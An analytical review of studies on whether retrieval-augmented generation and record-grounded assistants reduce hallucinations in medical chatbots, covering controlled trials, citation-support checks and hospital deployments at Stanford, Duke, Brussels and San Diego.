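A chatbot that reads a patient's notes correctly can still give bad advice if its medical knowledge is wrong. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can help by drawing on guidelines, textbooks or research papers. In most trials, models made fewer errors with retrieval than without it. But the benefit varies widely, and some of the most favourable results come from trials that measured something other than hallucination.

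### Where a retrieval system can fail

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe a fairly typical system in unusual detail. It answers questions about oral cancer from a 156-page German guideline:

1. Software splits the guideline into chunks of about 400 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 64 tokens, so a boundary is less likely to cut a recommendation in half.
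2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a question arrives, one search finds chunks with a similar meaning and another finds chunks that share its words.
4. The system merges the two rankings, has another model compare the top 20 chunks with the question, and keeps the best five.
5. The language model receives those five chunks along with the question and writes an answer.

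To merge the rankings, the system gives each chunk a score:

score = 1 / (60 + rank by meaning) + 1 / (60 + rank by wording)

The formula favours chunks that rank well in both searches. A chunk that comes third in both scores 0.0317, while one that comes first by meaning but tenth by wording scores 0.0307.

Splitting text into chunks can separate a dose from the condition attached to it, and tables often lose their layout when software converts them to plain text. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, suspect that tables caused problems in their system, because their guideline presents its key antibiotic advice in tables. Searches can fail because patients and guidelines use different words, such as "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant". The system can also rank the right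 chunk sixth when the model receives only the top five.

A model can also receive the right passage and not use it. It may overlook a detail in the middle of a long input, or answer from what it learned in pre-training instead. Fine-tuning on dialogues that contain no sources could make this worse, since it trains the model to answer without them, but none of the trials described here tested that.

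### Scoring the search and the answer separately

A score for the final answer can't tell a developer which step failed, so some teams also score the search. A common measure is

recall@5 = (relevant passages among the top five results) / (all relevant passages)

Vollmer and colleagues' system reached 92%. They also gave one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the correct section of the guideline directly, without a search. An LLM judge found no hallucinations in those answers and rated their accuracy 4.96 out of 5. With ordinary retrieval, the judge flagged hallucinations in 2% of DeepSeek's answers.

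In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026) scored more of the steps, using 109 questions that patients with heart failure and their carers might ask. Their system first sorts the questions. It answers factual ones with quotations from an educational website, adds advice to consult a professional for lifestyle questions, and declines questions that call for a diagnosis or a specific treatment.

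| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognising questions it should decline | 100% |
| Sorting the other questions correctly | 65% |
| Finding the right documents (recall@7) | 93% |
| Finding the right paragraphs | 83% |
| Finding the right sentences | 72.5% |

If the last two figures apply to documents the system had already found, the right paragraph reaches the model only about 77% of the time (0.93 × 0.83). Real patients would probably get worse results, because GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from the website's own pages, so the questions and sources likely share much of their vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues scored the answers by their overlap with reference answers and did not count hallucinations. A final step that refined the answers raised one overlap score by 24% and lowered another by 13%, so it's hard to tell whether it helped.

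A medical chatbot can make unsupported claims even when its search finds relevant text. In *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*, Jamil, Kavak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 210,791 Turkish medical questions and answers and connected it to a collection of hospital articles. The search put relevant text among its top five results for every test question, but the answers scored 0.91 for faithfulness, an automatic measure that splits an answer into claims and checks each against the retrieved text. This suggests that about one claim in eleven had no support in that text.

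### Trials that counted hallucinations

Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) report the clearest result in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*. They tested Llama 3.2 11B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, on 100 simulated questions about contrast media, the substances that make organs and blood vessels show up on scans. A radiologist who didn't know which model had written each answer found hallucinations in 8% of answers without retrieval and in none with it. Any clinical error that could change a patient's care, including a missing warning, counted as a hallucination.

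One question was about a three-year-old weighing 15 kg. Without retrieval, the model recommended 5 to 10 mL of contrast in total. With retrieval, it recommended 22.5 to 30 mL (1.5 to 2 mL per kilogram).

Finding no hallucinations in 100 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The collection was also made specifically for the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted its 66 short entries, and two radiologists edited them. Three larger cloud models also produced no hallucinations, even without retrieval. Retrieval brought the small model's hallucination rate down to that of the larger models, but the radiologist still ranked its answers behind those of all three on average.

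A chatbot for informed-consent consultations also hallucinated less with retrieval. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* reports hallucinations in 15 of 39 ChatGPT answers (38%) without retrieval and 5 of 52 (10%) with it. The two groups of questions differed in size, so this was not a strict comparison. In four of the five hallucinations that occurred with retrieval, the documents contained nothing about the question. Retrieval can't help in such cases, and the system needs another way to make the model reply that it has no answer.

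Vollmer and colleagues ran the strictest comparison, in which five models answered the same 50 questions with and without the guideline. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each answer alongside a reference answer, without information on which model wrote it or whether that model had used retrieval.

| Model | Hallucinations without retrieval | Hallucinations with retrieval | Gain in accuracy (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
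| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |

With retrieval, average hallucination rates fell from 42% to 4%, and on 25 further questions they fell from 32% to 1%. The accuracy gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek could be due to chance. Answers with retrieval were shorter, averaging 264 words instead of 484, which gives fewer chances for mistakes, but the fall in hallucinations remained after the team adjusted for length.

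The 42% probably overstates how often these models are wrong about oral cancer. Every model was prompted to give the official strength of each recommendation where possible, and about a third of the questions were specifically about these grades. A model without the guideline has to give them from memory, and the judge could count a wrong grade as a hallucination.

The experts' ratings also make the size of the effect doubtful. In an earlier round, three specialists flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% to 10% of answers from the four open models without retrieval, and in 7.3% of answers from a version of GPT-5 that had the guideline. In a later round, their overall rate was 16.5%, close to the judge's 18.2%. But by then they could tell which answers had used retrieval with 98.5% accuracy, even though software had removed the citations. Their expectations may have influenced their ratings,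 and the judge could have the same bias because it read the same text. The improvement is convincing because it appeared in all five models and again on new questions, but a tenfold reduction may not hold elsewhere.

Fine-tuning can reduce hallucinations as well as cause them. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* compared fine-tuning, retrieval and a combination of the two on advice after surgery. The average hallucination score (higher is worse) was 2.3 for the baseline model, 1.3 after fine-tuning, 1.4 with retrieval and 1.2 with both. The differences among the last three could be due to chance. The improvement from fine-tuning fits Hegselmann and colleagues' finding that the content of the training examples matters a great deal.

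### When accuracy stands in for hallucination

Other trials cited in favour of retrieval counted right and wrong answers. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) report in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* that retrieval raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on Swedish medical exam questions from 52.15% to 65.57%. They urge caution because they knew the questions and could add text tailored to answer them. They also note that their benchmark doesn't measure hallucinations directly.

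The two percentages seem to come from different sets of questions. The score with retrieval matches 320 correct answers on the 488 questions in the retrieval test. The score without it, 52.15%, matches 279 correct answers on the full set of 535, and no whole number of correct answers out of 488 gives that percentage. Retrieval raised the score on the 488 shared questions by between 8 and 18 percentage points, depending on how the model did on the other 47, but the developers could choose the right reading material for this test in advance.

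A system can also score well because its collection contains near-copies of the test questions. In *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models use descriptions of seizures to work out where in the brain the seizures began, with similar cases retrieved as examples. A simple program that relied on the most similar labelled cases scored 55.72 out of 100, but 48.97 when the team stopped cases from the same publication from appearing among both the labelled cases and the test cases.

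Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) report in *MEGA-RAG* that their system reduced hallucinations by more than 40%. Their main results, however, are based on answers to 890 yes-or-no public health questions. Their direct comparison of hallucinations uses a single question, about whether drinking silver ion water can prevent and treat viral infections. The counts below are for three set-ups of the same model, Llama 3 70B.

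| Set-up | Wrong "yes" answers | Wrong "no" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 224 | 72 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 121 | 210 | 62.8% |
| MEGA-RAG | 114 | 71 | 79.1% |

MEGA-RAG gave 44% fewer wrong answers than ordinary retrieval but only 37.5% fewer than the model without retrieval. The "more than 40%" may therefore be relative to ordinary retrieval, or may refer to wrong "yes" answers, which fell by 49%. Yuan and colleagues, however, repeat it as a fall in hallucinations compared with no retrieval.

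Ordinary retrieval did worse than no retrieval. It nearly halved the wrong "yes" answers but almost tripled the wrong "no" answers. This may be because Xu and colleagues built their collection from passages that covered the same topics but did not contain the answers. A model given no confirming evidence may well answer "no". MEGA-RAG also searches a database of medical relationships, writes several answers, compares them with each other and the evidence, and searches again if they conflict. Its better score could come from any of these additions.

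### A guideline that did not help

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues found no clear benefit from retrieval. They tested chatbots on 28 true-or-false questions about giving antibiotics before dental work to prevent infective endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with or without the American guideline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with it, at 62.9% and 69.3%, although both drops could be due to chance. When the prompt also told the models to act as an experienced dentist, retrieval slightly helped GPT-4o and Gemini but not Claude.

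This is weak evidence that retrieval does harm. One question is worth 3.6 percentage points, and the scores without retrieval came from the team's previous study, so the models may have changed in between. Mourão and Juliasse (2026) add in *Re*, a letter about the trial, that such results depend on the prompt and the search settings as well as on the model.

The scoring may also have penalised caution, because Rewthamrongsris and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer. With retrieval, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 42.1%, which is worse than guessing, and gave the same answer in all five runs to 96.4% of the questions. A model that often replied that the passages didn't answer the question would get a score like this, although a grounded chatbot should reply that way when its sources are insufficient.

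Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest that large models had already learned the guideline in pre-training and so had little to gain from retrieval. Vollmer and colleagues' results partly support this, since their strongest models gained the least in accuracy. But those models still hallucinated much less with retrieval. Answer length may explain the difference, because a reply of several hundred words has room for invented details that a one-word reply lacks.

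Searching in several steps may help where a single search falls short. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes a system that breaks a question into possible diagnoses and looks for evidence on each. The paper reports consistent gains in diagnostic accuracy across 25 models.

### The 2026 systematic review

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviews 44 studies, 18 of them on retrieval, and reports that retrieval reduces hallucinations by 30% to 50%. But it explains this range as a reduction in factual errors on medical questions, which could include wrong answers that are not hallucinations. It also gives a figure of 85% to 95% for human oversight, describing it as a reduction in hallucinations in one place and as overall accuracy in another.

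Basu and Huynh also state that most of the studies gave qualitative assessments instead of standardised measurements. If that is true of the 18 studies of retrieval, fewer than nine of them measured hallucination in a standardised way. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, and the reviewers rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality. Seven of the 44 were systematic reviews, so some experiments may be counted more than once. The range of 30% to 50% is best read as a rough summary of mixed results, and it can't be used to predict how retrieval would affect a particular chatbot.

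### Whether the cited sources support the answer

Retrieval lets a chatbot cite its sources, so readers can in principle check its claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article from October 2026, distinguishes three things to check: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation.

A model can invent references even when retrieval supplies real documents. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, a model answered 100 consumer questions about eye health and invented 45.3% of its references without retrieval and 18.8% with it.

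Researchers at Stanford tested whether sources support the claims, using a system called SourceCheckup. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes how it works:

1. A language model writes medical questions based on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. The chatbot under test answers each question and lists its sources.
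3. The system splits the answer into individual statements.
4. GPT-4 checks whether at least one of the listed sources supports each statement.

Physicians checked hundreds of statements by hand, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This comparison gives the model an advantage, as it did with VeriFact, because the model is compared with a consensus and the physicians with each other. The team then tested five chatbots on 1,200 questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

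GPT-4 with web search performed best. Its links worked, while the other four models gave many invalid web addresses. But up to 30% of its statements had no support in any source it listed, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. Only about 10% of Gemini Pro's responses were fully supported by the sources it listed.

These figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If every statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with five statements would contain at least one unsupported statement about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The actual share was under half, so some answers probably had good sources throughout while others had poor ones, which would happen if the search returned poor results for a whole question.

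In one case, GPT-4 recommended 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. This is a standard setting for such devices, but the cited source discussed only biphasic ones. In another case, GPT-4 contradicted its source by stating that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone. The source had concluded that the evidence did not support giving each criterion equal weight.

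The results were worst for questions like those real patients ask. Only 30% of GPT-4's answers to the Reddit-based questions were fully supported by their sources. Such questions often have no clear answer and draw on several areas of medicine, so one source rarely covers everything.

Newer systems may do better than the GPT-4 of early 2024, but the problem remains. In Vollmer and colleagues' trial, 51% to 89% of citations were grounded in the retrieved guideline text, depending on the model. That check used the system's own logs and isn't equivalent to Stanford's, which examined whether a source supported each statement.

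### What medical texts cannot reveal about a patient

Medical texts can correct a chatbot's knowledge of medicine, but they contain nothing about the person asking. In Wada and colleagues' question about the child, the collection supplied the dose per kilogram, but the weight came from the question. If the question had omitted the weight and the chatbot had assumed 25 kg, the same rule would have given 37.5 to 50 mL instead of the correct 22.5 to 30 mL. A checker that used the same guideline would have missed the error, because the dose is correct for a child of 25 kg.

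Another of their scenarios involved metformin and a contrast scan but included no information on whether the patient took metformin. With retrieval, the model added a step-by-step protocol for handling this. The protocol is useful general advice, but only the patient or the patient's notes can show whether it applies.

Most trials of retrieval do not test for invented patient details. Only five of Vollmer and colleagues' 50 questions were case descriptions, and a case description normally supplies the relevant facts. The fall from 42% to 4% therefore mainly shows that models reproduce a guideline better when they are given its text.

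Retrieval could even encourage this kind of error. If a patient asks what dose of metformin they take and the search returns a passage giving 500 mg twice a day as a usual dose, having that number in the model's input makes it more likely to appear in the answer. A doctor model trained on dialogues in which doctors recite records the model can't see might be especially prone to present that number as the patient's own dose.

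## Observations of note-grounded assistants in hospitals

Several hospitals now let clinicians question an assistant that answers from the patient's record. Their reports describe errors on complete records, which are far longer than the 26-sentence excerpts in ArchEHR-QA. But none of them ran the same model without the record, so their error rates can't show how many errors grounding prevented.

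### Stanford's ChatEHR

Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe ChatEHR, a chat window inside Stanford's electronic record system. It answers a question in four steps:

1. The clinician opens ChatEHR from a patient's record and chooses which kinds of data to include and how far back to go.
2. The system collects those data from the live record and puts them in the model's input.
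3. It chooses a model according to the length of the record. If the record is too long for that model, the system splits it, processes the parts in parallel and combines the responses.
4. The model answers under instructions to use only facts from the notes, to avoid filling gaps with general medical knowledge, and to tell the user when the information is missing.

According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), an early version of the platform used a database that updated only overnight. The team switched to live data because clinicians need current information.

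Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, in September 2025. By the time of Shah and colleagues' paper, 1,075 people had completed the training video, which stressed checking ChatEHR's answers, and about 100 used the tool each day. They report 23,000 sessions in the first three months, but elsewhere count 16,427 conversations and 23,633 responses for the same period, so the 23,000 figure probably refers to responses. About two-thirds of queries involved more than 120,000 tokens.

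#### Errors per summary

To estimate the error rate, the team checked all 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations. They used a version of VeriFact that checked short passages instead of single claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each passage, using up to 200 similar passages from the record as evidence. The team called a statement a hallucination if the record didn't support it and an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it.

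The judge found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. About half of the summaries contained at most one error in total, so the other half averaged at least 3.7 errors. In a pilot that summer, 447 summaries had averaged 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies. The small improvement may only reflect a change in users or questions.

In the ChatEHR pilot, contradictions were about twice as common as unsupported additions, whereas nearly all the errors in the summaries that Hegselmann and colleagues studied were unsupported additions. In a manual review of the pilot, most errors involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done something, or the overall plan of care. For example, the model confused tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem. With this much text in its input, the model seems to misread the record more often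 than it adds unsupported information.

The judge had to reject any fact that a reader could infer only with outside knowledge. As in the Augnito study of consultation notes, a more lenient standard would probably have lowered the count. Shah and colleagues don't give the number of statements per summary, so the share that was wrong is unknown. They also don't report the judge's ratings of the possible harm from each summary.

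The check covered only summaries, although clinicians more often phrased their queries as questions. Clinicians also chose what to ask and which data to include. A doctor who learns that ChatEHR mixes up dates may stop asking about them, which would lower the error rate without improving the model.

#### Whether clinicians check the answers

Shah and colleagues warn that staff may check AI-written text less as they get used to it. They recommend tracking how often users open the source documents, but report no such figures. At the time, ChatEHR did not automatically cite its sources, so users had to search the record to check a statement.

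One case from the pilot shows why clinicians might still want the tool. A pathologist had used almost 70 stains on a lymph node and couldn't identify the cancer. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution in the patient's record, which led to a definite answer. The pathologist could confirm that diagnosis by examining the tissue again, but someone reading a summary may have no reason to check a wrong date.

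### Duke's Scout and its randomised trial

Duke's assistant, Scout, links its statements to the patient's record, as Gao, Balu and colleagues describe in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. A language model plans the search and runs smaller programs that collect notes, test results or medicines. Each program passes the identifying number of every item it uses to the final answer, so a user can click a citation to see the original data. For notes, an "evidence card" displays the relevant passage.

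The team compared Scout with ordinary use of the record in a randomised crossover trial. Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed the same kind of task, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion, for ten patients. They used Scout for five patients and the record alone for the other five, in random order. Senior physicians then scored the finished work without knowing whether the participant had used Scout.

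| Outcome | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Perceived workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Accuracy (0–10) | 8.08 | 8.28 |
| Completeness (0–10) | 7.39 | 8.23 |
| Relevance (0–10) | 8.50 | 8.55 |

Scout cut the time by 37.6% and clearly reduced the perceived workload. The small gain in accuracy could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61). But the team had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point, and the results rule out a larger loss.

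This is good evidence that staff can work faster with Scout without producing less accurate work. It is weaker evidence about Scout's own accuracy, because participants were instructed to verify its output and could also consult the ordinary record. If Scout invented a dose and a nurse removed it, the evaluator never saw the mistake. The comparison group also had no AI, so the trial doesn't isolate the benefit of grounding. Participants timed themselves and knew which tool they were using, which could have affected the time and workload results.

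The times include any checking participants did, but Gao and colleagues don't report how often participants opened the citations. Participants rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, even though the evaluators found no loss of quality. The researchers suggest that people feel less sure of information they haven't found themselves.

#### Checking the judge by hand

The team also checked Scout's output for the 70 patient cases in the trial, before any correction by participants. They used the prompts from the Stanford study, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. GPT-4.1 flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, a combined 0.73 errors per output, and flagged no errors in 47 of the outputs. That rate is well below ChatEHR's total of 2.33, but the tasks, records and judges differed, so the figures don't establish that Scout is more accurate.

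People then reviewed every claim in the outputs for five patients. The judge had approved 170 of the 187 claims, and the reviewers agreed with every approval. The judge had flagged the other 17, but the record supported 11 of them. Two of the remaining six were also correct but lacked a proper citation, leaving four errors, or about 2% of the claims.

If the Stanford judge had raised false alarms at the same rate as Duke's, ChatEHR's 2.33 errors per summary would fall to about 0.8. This calculation is only illustrative, because the hospitals used different judges and Duke's reviewers checked so few patients, but it suggests that the Stanford figures could be far too high.

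The reviewers found some related content in the record for every claim they reviewed. Some of the real errors came from old information that a newer note contradicted. Citations offer limited protection against this. Suppose Scout reports that a patient takes 500 mg of metformin and links to last year's clinic letter, but a newer note lists 850 mg. A doctor who clicks the link will see 500 mg in the letter and miss the error unless they notice the date or check newer notes.

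Duke also ran a pilot of Scout in which more than 200 users submitted 6,641 queries between September and December 2025. Users rated 277 of the responses (4.2%) and gave 62.5% of those four or five stars out of five. Because they rated so few responses, these ratings are a poor guide to how often Scout was right.

### Relying on clinicians to report errors

The evidence from a hospital in Brussels depends mainly on users' ratings. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc that runs on the hospital's own server and has no internet access. For each question, the system gives the model the patient's allergies, conditions, medicines and immunisations, each with the date of entry. It then adds up to 20 internal documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters. It can also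 retrieve medical literature and records from other institutions.

Every answer comes with a list of the documents the system consulted, and users can open them from the record. But the list applies to the whole answer, so a doctor still has to work out which document supports a particular statement.

In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 18 of them used it daily. They reported one hallucination, in which the assistant stated that the team was considering palliative care for a patient. The notes didn't mention this, but the physician said it was true.

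The Brussels assistant may have hallucinated more than the one time reported, because the physicians rated only 47 of its 815 responses. About 142 of the conversations began with a request for a summary, and at ChatEHR's rate, that many summaries would contain about 100 hallucinations. The Brussels assistant may have been more accurate than ChatEHR, and Stanford's judge probably counted too many hallucinations, but Griot and colleagues could easily have missed most of the errors.

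Responses with positive ratings can contain errors too. One physician gave a response a thumbs-up but commented that it had described a patient's eye surgery incorrectly. Five of the 28 physicians stopped using the assistant after trying it, so later ratings came mostly from those who found it useful enough to continue.

The hospital then opened the assistant to all staff. From May to October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, but they rated fewer than 1% of the responses, giving 90 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary feedback isn't enough to monitor such a system and suggest also checking random samples of conversations. They did not count errors systematically.

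In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians at the University of California San Diego tested a summary tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, on recent patient records before the hospital adopted it. In comments on 147 summaries, they reported 46 cases of missing information and only 5 of hallucinated or wrong information. In one of the five, the summary described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate, although the cardiology note had described it as severe.

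Some of the omissions occurred because the tool could process only 8,192 tokens, far fewer than newer models can. But the tool also left out facts from notes it had processed, such as tests to prepare a patient for a kidney transplant. Kahl and colleagues note that missing information is harder to notice than hallucinations, so the physicians may have overlooked further omissions. The judges at Stanford and Duke were set up to find unsupported statements, so their counts don't measure omissions.

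### The models behind these assistants

These assistants run mainly on large general-purpose models. Scout uses OpenAI's GPT models, the Brussels assistant uses Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the Epic tool in San Diego used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Shah and colleagues don't name the model behind ChatEHR's chat window, but its router can choose among several. An earlier Stanford tool offered 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

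None of the papers describes training these models on synthetic doctor-patient dialogues, so their results provide little evidence about a small doctor model such as the LLaMA2-7B trained on NoteChat, which has about one-thirtieth as many parameters as Qwen3-235B. The Brussels limit of 50,000 characters is roughly 12,000 tokens of English text, far more than BioMistral can process. A small model may also have learned from its training dialogues to state details without seeing a note, and it might still sometimes state unsupported details when given a record.

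Hospitals have a financial reason to try smaller models. The Brussels server cost $400,000, though the hospital also uses it for other work. Griot and colleagues suggest that smaller models could handle many search and summary tasks on hardware costing less than $50,000. They did not test a smaller model in the hospital, so a hospital that switched to one would have to measure the errors again.

Hospitals can also connect a commercial chatbot to their electronic health records instead of building their own chatbot. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced this option in ChatGPT for Healthcare.

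### When patients read the answers

Clinicians can catch errors that patients would miss. The physician in San Diego knew the difference between severe and moderate valve disease and had the cardiology note to compare with the summary. A patient who read only the summary might be reassured. Few patients could tell that a chatbot had misreported a scan, though they do know some things clinicians don't, and someone who takes metformin every morning may well spot a wrong dose.

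A true statement can cause harm if a patient reads it too soon. The Brussels physician already knew that palliative care was under discussion, but a patient using the same assistant might have learned this before any doctor raised the subject.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and lets users in the United States connect their medical records to it, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026). An independent test, described in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), used 60 written cases instead of users' records. The test measured whether the chatbot recommended care with the right urgency, not how often it invented a diagnosis or a dose.
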